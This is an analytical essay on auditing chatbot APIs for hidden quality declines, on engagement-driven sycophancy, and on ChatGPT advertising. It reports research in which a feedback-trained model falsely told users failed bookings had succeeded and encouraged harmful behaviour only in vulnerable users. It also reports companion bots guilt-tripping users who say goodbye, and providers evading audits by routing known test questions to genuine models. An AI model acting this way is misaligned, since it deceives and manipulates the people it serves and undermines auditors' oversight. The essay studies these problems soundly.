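Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the share of correct answers is p₁ before and p₂ after, and each date has its own random sample of questions, the number needed on each date is approximately

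n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. For a fall from 80% to 78%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 answers. The last column shows how long it would take to collect the required answers at 50 a day, a realistic pace for long programming tasks.

| Correct answers | Questions on each date | Time at 50 a day |
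|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 6 days |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 3 weeks |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 4 months |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 17 months |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many test questions, so a series of small cuts is much harder to catch than one large cut. A daily score based on 50 fresh questions is weak evidence of a change, because it can easily move by 10 points in either direction when the model is the same.

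An auditor can detect a decline much better by asking the same questions on both dates and comparing the answers one by one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the questions that the model got right on one date and wrong on the other. If the model hasn't got worse, such a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a loss.

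Suppose 200 of 2,000 answers flip, 120 from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by two percentage points. The chance of getting at least 120 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.3%, so the fall is probably real. If 10% of answers flip, the auditor needs about 2,000 questions to detect a two-point fall, instead of 6,500. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, found that their method could detect falls as small as 0.3%. Some answers flip even when the model is unchanged, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with which requests a server handles together.

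### Trackers and their cost

Several people have tried to run such tests continuously and publish the results. DailyBench monitored five models through their APIs but stopped after 40 days because it cost too much, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

Code Canary avoids most of the cost by asking programmers to rate their own sessions with coding agents. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) describes a ten-second form about code quality and the number of corrections needed. Unlike a benchmark, the ratings cover real work in the real product. But user ratings bring back the problem of rising expectations. A sudden fall in one tool's ratings would be better evidence of a fault than a fall across every tool, which might reflect a change in the users.

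Automatically marked tests can also miss things that matter to users. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). An agent's code could therefore become messier while its benchmark score stayed the same.

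### Comparing answers without marking them

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed doesn't need to grade its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of text, one from a trusted copy of a model and one from the service under test. It pairs answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the words or characters match. If answers from different collections match less often than answers from the same collection, the two sources probably differ. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and repeat the calculation.

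The test detected changes such as quantization with a median probability of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) through which nine companies sold four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

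An endpoint can differ from the original model without being worse. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but in the examples their answers were less varied than the original model's, which some users might prefer. On a coding task, the measured distance between endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed every test and was one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind at the time.

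Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each token. Its method can detect one step of additional training by requesting a single token, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many services don't report these probabilities, so Chauvin and Lalanne's team developed a method that needs only the text a model returns.

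A model on its least random setting normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To detect such a change, an auditor finds several border inputs, records the answers, and checks later whether both tokens still appear.

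The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together.ai's public list of changes confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The endpoints tested were cheap and mostly unlike the leading chatbots, and the method doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. An auditor could still use it to decide when to run a larger and more expensive test.

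### Providers that want to pass

A dishonest provider can make a decline harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors could catch a provider that sells access to one model and secretly runs another.

Software that identifies a model by its writing style had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time in earlier work, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a quantized copy. Asking the model its name was no more reliable, because a system prompt can make it give a different one. Gao's test stopped working when the provider used the substitute model for only one answer in five. Benchmarks often failed too. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

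That last result is partly reassuring, since a substitution that barely affects the answers does little harm. But the harm can fall mainly on particular tasks. When quantized, the smaller Llama-3-8B lost less than half a point on general knowledge, but its average score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Token probabilities gave the strongest signal, but a company can stop reporting them, and an auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a later method designed to be harder for providers to spot, but it also requires a genuine copy.

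Resellers are easier to check than the companies that make the models, because an auditor can buy the same model from its maker and compare the two. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

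No outsider has a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6 to compare with the one Anthropic or OpenAI serves. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore focuses on whether a model sold under the same name still has the configuration that was evaluated. The only available reference is the model's past behaviour. An auditor who starts collecting answers after complaints begin is too late to record that behaviour.

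### Proof of which model ran

Providers could also prove which model they used. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the provider can't tamper with, and sign a statement identifying the code and model inside. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia chip, it processed about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% less with a single request. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that customers have to trust the chip maker, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips, which rules out part of Anthropic's service.

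A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The auditor sends a question, receives an answer with a proof, and checks the proof against the commitment. A provider that had swapped the model could not produce a valid proof.

The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of inference is the time needed to generate them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, although checking the proof takes less than three. Rounding is also a problem. Existing systems usually prove the calculation for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, and on long answers the real model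 can diverge from it, leaving an honest provider unable to prove its answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs.

Schemes that need less computation give weaker guarantees or check less of the calculation. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scheme adds about 1% to the provider's computing time for a Llama 2 model. If that holds for much larger models, the extra computing time will no longer be a good reason for providers to refuse.

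A proof covers only what the provider has committed to. In the spring of 2026, a bug in the program surrounding Claude Code's model erased the model's reasoning, but Anthropic could still have proved that the right model was answering users.

### What the tests miss

Nearly all of these methods test the API, but most people use an app, and an app can have faults that don't affect the API, as Claude Code did. Testing the app is slow. In June 2026, ChatGPT Plus had a limit of 160 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would need about five days to ask 6,500 questions, and OpenAI might change the product again before the test finished.

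A fresh test account also differs from one somebody has used for a year, because the chatbot may draw on that person's saved memories and past conversations. The company may be testing a change on a small share of its customers. If the change affects 2% of accounts, an auditor with 20 accounts has about a one in three chance of including any of them.

Accuracy tests reveal little about whether a chatbot's recommendations serve its users or the company that owns it. A chatbot that began recommending whichever laptop earned the company the highest commission would score the same as before in mathematics, medicine and code. An auditor might detect the change by comparing its answers from before and after, if the prompts included questions about laptops. The auditor would still need to know who was paying the company, because better information about laptops could also change the recommendations.

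Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by writing private questions that resemble ordinary requests. But the most efficient way to detect a small decline is to repeat the same questions, and each repetition gives the provider another chance to recognise them.

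## Tuning chatbots for engagement

Some changes can make a chatbot worse while pleasing its users, unlike a hidden cut in quality, which most users would object to if they discovered it. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may get higher ratings and more return visits than one that points out the flaw. A company that uses ratings and visits to decide how its chatbot should behave can therefore serve its users worse while those measures improve.

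### How users' approval shapes a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepares a model for ChatGPT. After a model's initial training, engineers train it on examples of ideal responses and then use reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

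Users' reactions can therefore enter training directly, as one of the reward signals. They also help the company decide whether to release a finished candidate. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of people using the old one. If the new version does well, OpenAI releases it to everyone, and their reactions provide data for the next round.

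Tuning can make a chatbot flattering even if nobody wants it to be. If people reward agreement slightly more often than disagreement, many small updates will push the model towards agreement.

Chai, a companion app where people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters, used the same loop to pursue engagement deliberately. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model trained to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one this model scored highest. Chai did not need to pay anyone to rate the replies, because its users had already shown which ones kept them talking.

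In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues also compared scoring models that predicted different things. The table shows the change relative to having no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
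| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people wanted rewritten improved retention about twice as much as favouring replies that kept people talking longest, but it barely lengthened conversations. So a company can increase retention, which is one kind of engagement, by giving users fewer bad answers, which is good for users. Irvine and colleagues took longer chats as a sign that people were enjoying themselves, but did not ask people whether they were glad to have spent the extra time.

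### Liking an answer and endorsing it later

Immediate reactions can be misleading because people may like an answer today and regret it later. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a plan, and 40 of the plans have a serious flaw. A candid version of the chatbot praises the 60 sound plans and points out the flaw in the others, while a flattering version praises all 100. If people give a thumbs-up to 80% of the praise and 50% of the criticism, the flattering version gets 80 thumbs-ups and the candid version gets 68.

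Six months later, when the same people know how their plans turned out, they endorse 90% of the answers that judged a plan correctly but only 10% of those that praised a flawed one.

| Version | Thumbs-up during the A/B test | Answers endorsed six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 68 | 90 |
| Flattering | 80 | 58 |

The flattering version scores 12 points higher in the test but later serves people 32 points worse. If f is the share of plans with a flaw, its lead in the test is f × (0.8 − 0.5) and its later shortfall is f × (0.9 − 0.1). Both grow as flawed plans become more common, so the flattering version has its largest lead in the test when people most need criticism.

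Testing more users would not help, since it would only measure the 12-point lead more precisely. A longer test might help, but only if people whose plans failed blamed the chatbot and used it less. Many would blame something else, or never find out what they would have learned from a candid answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic update that it withdrew in April 2025 from ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, was much more detailed.

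According to that account, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w. The candid reply has the higher total when w is below 0.5. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, even though the candid one still scores higher on the main signal.

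OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version, while some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

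The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results looked good.

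The two accounts are good evidence that user feedback can make a chatbot more sycophantic, partly because they are embarrassing to the company that wrote them. They do not show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Return rates and a target for daily users

OpenAI's accounts contain little about the business considerations behind the decision. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned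 daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the April update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rates therefore seem to have counted in HH's favour, alongside the ratings that OpenAI described. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

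When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was sycophantic too, according to Sam Altman's description of the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding, so users could not have the improved abilities without the flattery, at least for a while.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and OpenAI now lets users choose its personality.

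This is the clearest public evidence of commercial pressure on how ChatGPT treats its users, though some of it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. It does not prove that OpenAI used flattery to meet the target. Better answers can also attract more daily users, and people who missed the warmer model may have had good reasons for wanting it back.

OpenAI replied that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but weaker for someone who returns for hours every day because the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion.

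Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Neither finding shows how many of these people would have had the same problems without ChatGPT.

More engagement is not necessarily better for users. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

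### Learning whom to flatter

The April update made ChatGPT more flattering for everybody, which is why people noticed so quickly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can also learn to behave badly towards only a few of its users. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

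In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

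The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Williams and colleagues made just 2% of the simulated users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they had written about themselves and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple example shows why training on ratings would favour this. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of vulnerable users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval rates are as follows.

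| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful impulses | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Harming every user would sharply lower a chatbot's ratings, but harming only the vulnerable ones raises them by one point. A company that looked at average approval would see a small improvement, and a random sample of 50 conversations would include about one with a vulnerable user.

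Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In the booking example, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

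These experiments used small models and no real people, and the researchers built the bad incentives into the simulated ratings. They show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. A real product would still have the incentive if even a small minority of users rewarded harmful answers.

A chatbot with memory also has plenty of information about its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how context affects a model's answers. Stored profiles of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but said in May 2025 that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

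### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps are a useful place to look for tactics that increase engagement, because many of their users say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving.

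| App | Manipulative replies | Adverts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it was the only one of the six that sold no premium features. The average rate for the other five was 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues think the difference reflects what the apps are for. The figures fit that explanation, but six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from other factors. The two apps with the highest rates had adverts, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Chai had published its method for rewarding longer conversations two years earlier.

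The audit cannot show whether anyone designed these replies. A chatbot playing a clingy character may produce them because its training data contains similar dialogue, but the company still chooses whether to leave them in.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, after which they could leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The neutral reply was slightly plainer in the second experiment.

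| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages | Likelihood of stopping use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Acts as if it were grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

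The hint kept people talking out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and others wrote back out of politeness or irritation. Among a sample of participants who sent at least one more message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Those who received it reported no more enjoyment than those who got a neutral goodbye.

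Users' disapproval does little to discourage the most effective tactic, the hint. Pleading and grabbing made people more likely to say they would quit, so a sensible company would avoid them. The hint kept people six times as long as the neutral reply and had no measurable effect on their intention to quit. It closely resembles the teaser-style phrasing that OpenAI cut back in ChatGPT in March 2026. However, 82 extra seconds is little time for a user to lose, and the study did not follow anyone long enough to see whether the effect wears off or builds up.

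### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher on average. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or 87%, because the paper's chart shows differences from the human baseline.

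They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows the effect of agreeable replies relative to disagreeable ones.

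| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with varied source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Neither changing the tone from warm to machine-like nor telling people that the reply came from a human affected these results. In an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants in the live chat rated the agreeable chatbot 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. This is the gap between immediate approval and later benefit that the invented A/B test assumed, although participants did not report back months later.

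An important limitation of the live experiment is that its disagreeable chatbot was not neutral. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the measured difference may come from people being put off by a harsh critic. The "dependence" in the title refers to what people said they would do, not to how often they later used a chatbot.

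Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

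Another 2026 paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, reports five studies with 3,075 people, and its title states the main finding. One study randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and tracked their attitudes to their relationships over time. This design is better than a single conversation for testing whether the effects last.

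The 11 models in Cheng's study date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since, so the percentages don't measure how today's chatbots behave. Hall and Hart's result suggests that agreeable defaults persisted, but it concerns only one model.

Not all validation is harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them. Other users valued the support and compared it to techniques from psychotherapy. A sympathetic answer may be the useful one for someone who is isolated or ashamed, and an average effect on willingness to apologise doesn't show what that person needs.

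### Whether longer conversations make money

Each message costs a chatbot company money to answer, so its incentive to prolong conversations depends on how users pay.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company 2 cents. At 300 messages a month, the company makes $14. If it tunes the chatbot so that the subscriber sends 400, it makes only $12. The extra messages reduce that month's profit, but they can be worthwhile if they also make people less likely to cancel.

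When adverts fund a chatbot, each message a user sends brings in revenue. If a message costs 2 cents to answer and adverts earn 3 cents, a user who goes from 300 to 400 messages a month raises the monthly profit from $3 to $4. If adverts earn only 1 cent per message, every extra message adds to the loss.

| Case | Messages a month | Monthly result | Share leaving each month | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
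| Subscription, before tuning | 300 | $14 | 10% | $140 |
| Subscription, longer chats only | 400 | $12 | 10% | $120 |
| Subscription, longer chats and fewer cancellations | 400 | $12 | 7% | $171 |
| Adverts at 3 cents, before tuning | 300 | $3 | 10% | $30 |
| Adverts at 3 cents, longer chats only | 400 | $4 | 10% | $40 |
| Adverts at 1 cent, before tuning | 300 | −$3 | 10% | −$30 |
| Adverts at 1 cent, longer chats only | 400 | −$4 | 10% | −$40 |

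A subscription therefore rewards a company for retaining users. Advertising can reward it for prolonging their conversations, but only when the adverts beside an answer earn more than the answer costs. A free user who brought in $1 a year from adverts and cost $4.50 in inference would be in the position shown in the last two rows.

Chai's results fit this distinction. Predicting whether users would ask for a different reply raised retention by 25% but lengthened conversations by less than 4%, which is close to what a company that relies on flat subscriptions would want. Chai also found that choosing from eight possible replies instead of four made conversations about 7% longer but doubled inference costs, so it stayed with four.

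The GPT-4o episode happened nine months before OpenAI announced plans to test adverts in ChatGPT, so advertising revenue cannot have been the direct reward for making the model more agreeable. The measure Hill and Valentino-DeVries described was whether people came back, which is valuable to a company that sells subscriptions and wants to impress investors. Flattery can be profitable with or without adverts if it increases retention, and adverts could add a reason to prolong each visit.

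### Sycophancy without a profit motive

An organisation with no commercial interest in engagement could still produce a sycophantic chatbot. Many AI developers pay people to compare answers and train their models on the choices. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes that earlier research traces sycophancy at least partly to such preference data, because people reward agreeable answers.

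The models in Cheng's study also suggest that user feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, which people can run without sending ratings or usage data back to the developer. The GPT-4o version was from November 2024, five months before the update that added the extra thumbs-up signal. The open-weight models and GPT-4o all endorsed users' actions far more than people did. Most of the developers are still commercial companies, so this does not rule out a commercial influence on the training. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from feedback and how much from the text that models first learn from.

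Lee concludes from Hall and Hart's experiment that chatbots are agreeable largely because people choose agreeable ones. This has some merit, but users choose among the versions that companies offer them, usually based on a few conversations. The company has far more evidence, from its own tests, its staff's objections and, if it asks, users' opinions months later.

The profit motive probably matters most once a company knows its chatbot is sycophantic. Reducing sycophancy need not be expensive. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, telling chatbots not to simply agree with users cut the number of replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8%. But a company that makes such a change may get lower ratings and fewer returning users, as OpenAI feared after GPT-5, and it has to decide how much of a drop to accept.

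## Advertising and paid influence in chatbot answers

When advertisers pay to reach a chatbot's users, the company that runs it has to decide how much, if at all, those payments can influence its answers. OpenAI says it keeps adverts entirely outside ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have shown that a company could easily put paid influence inside such answers.

### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 for every thousand views, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. By late March, advertising revenue was running at more than $100 million a year, and OpenAI was preparing tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

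In May, OpenAI introduced Ads Manager, which lets businesses buy ChatGPT adverts themselves, and allowed them to bid for clicks instead of views (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). By then, US advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in (Digiday, *Expand thoughtfully*). In August, OpenAI expanded advertising to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and then to 31 European countries. On 31 August, it announced an annual run rate of $1 billion, or about $1 for each weekly user (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

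ChatGPT adverts were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83 countries, but its own figures of 63 in September and 26 new ones add up to 89. The Information put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's October figure includes every advertiser that has ever run a campaign, so the number active at any one time may be much smaller.

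In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused advertising space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Both companies make software that places adverts across many websites.

In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for an outcome such as a purchase. A company that charges by the view earns more by showing more adverts. If it charges by the click, it earns most from users who are ready to buy, so an answer that makes someone want a new laptop is worth more to it than advice to keep the old one. This gives the company a financial interest in the answer's content, even if the advert appears outside the answer.

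### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises OpenAI's description of the system. The main steps are:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It uses these to search an index for adverts that might match.
3. A language model trained for the task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
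4. Filters remove adverts that are ineligible, irrelevant, duplicated or against the rules, and keep campaigns within their budgets.
5. An auction chooses the advert and sets the price.
6. A last check can drop an advert that is inappropriate or has arrived too late.
7. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advert appears below the answer with a label.

The model that proposes adverts does not set their price, and the advertising system runs on separate code and models from the system that writes the answer. If the advertising system fails, the user still gets an answer on time. However, the advertising system uses the current chat to select adverts and, depending on the country and the user's settings, can also use past chats and other information from the user's account.

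OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI does not publish the formula. In the usual version, the company multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advert with the highest product wins. The winner pays just enough to have stayed ahead of the runner-up:

price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance.

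Suppose someone asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $4 a click and has a relevance of 0.5, for a product of 2.0. A grocer bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8, for a product of 2.4. The grocer wins and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 / 0.8). For comparison, OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5.

The highest bidder therefore doesn't always win, but whether this helps the user depends on how OpenAI measures relevance. If relevance mainly means the chance of a click, the auction picks the advert with the highest expected revenue, which may not be the most useful one. OpenAI says the system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but doesn't say how much weight it gives to each.

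Advertisers see only totals such as views, clicks and purchases, not the conversations themselves. But they can describe the kinds of conversation they want to appear in, and they can put tracking codes in their links. A removals company that advertises beside chats about moving abroad could therefore guess what a visitor from ChatGPT had been discussing.

### What answer independence promises

OpenAI set out its advertising principles in January, before the test began, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The main one is answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to label adverts, keep them separate from answers, never sell users' data to advertisers and always offer a way to avoid adverts.

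Another principle is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could keep this promise and still pursue a target for daily users, like the one it set for its staff in late 2025.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found the adverts "harmless enough", but OpenAI's pledges reminded him of those from Google and Facebook. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying adverts, which he saw as a large loophole.

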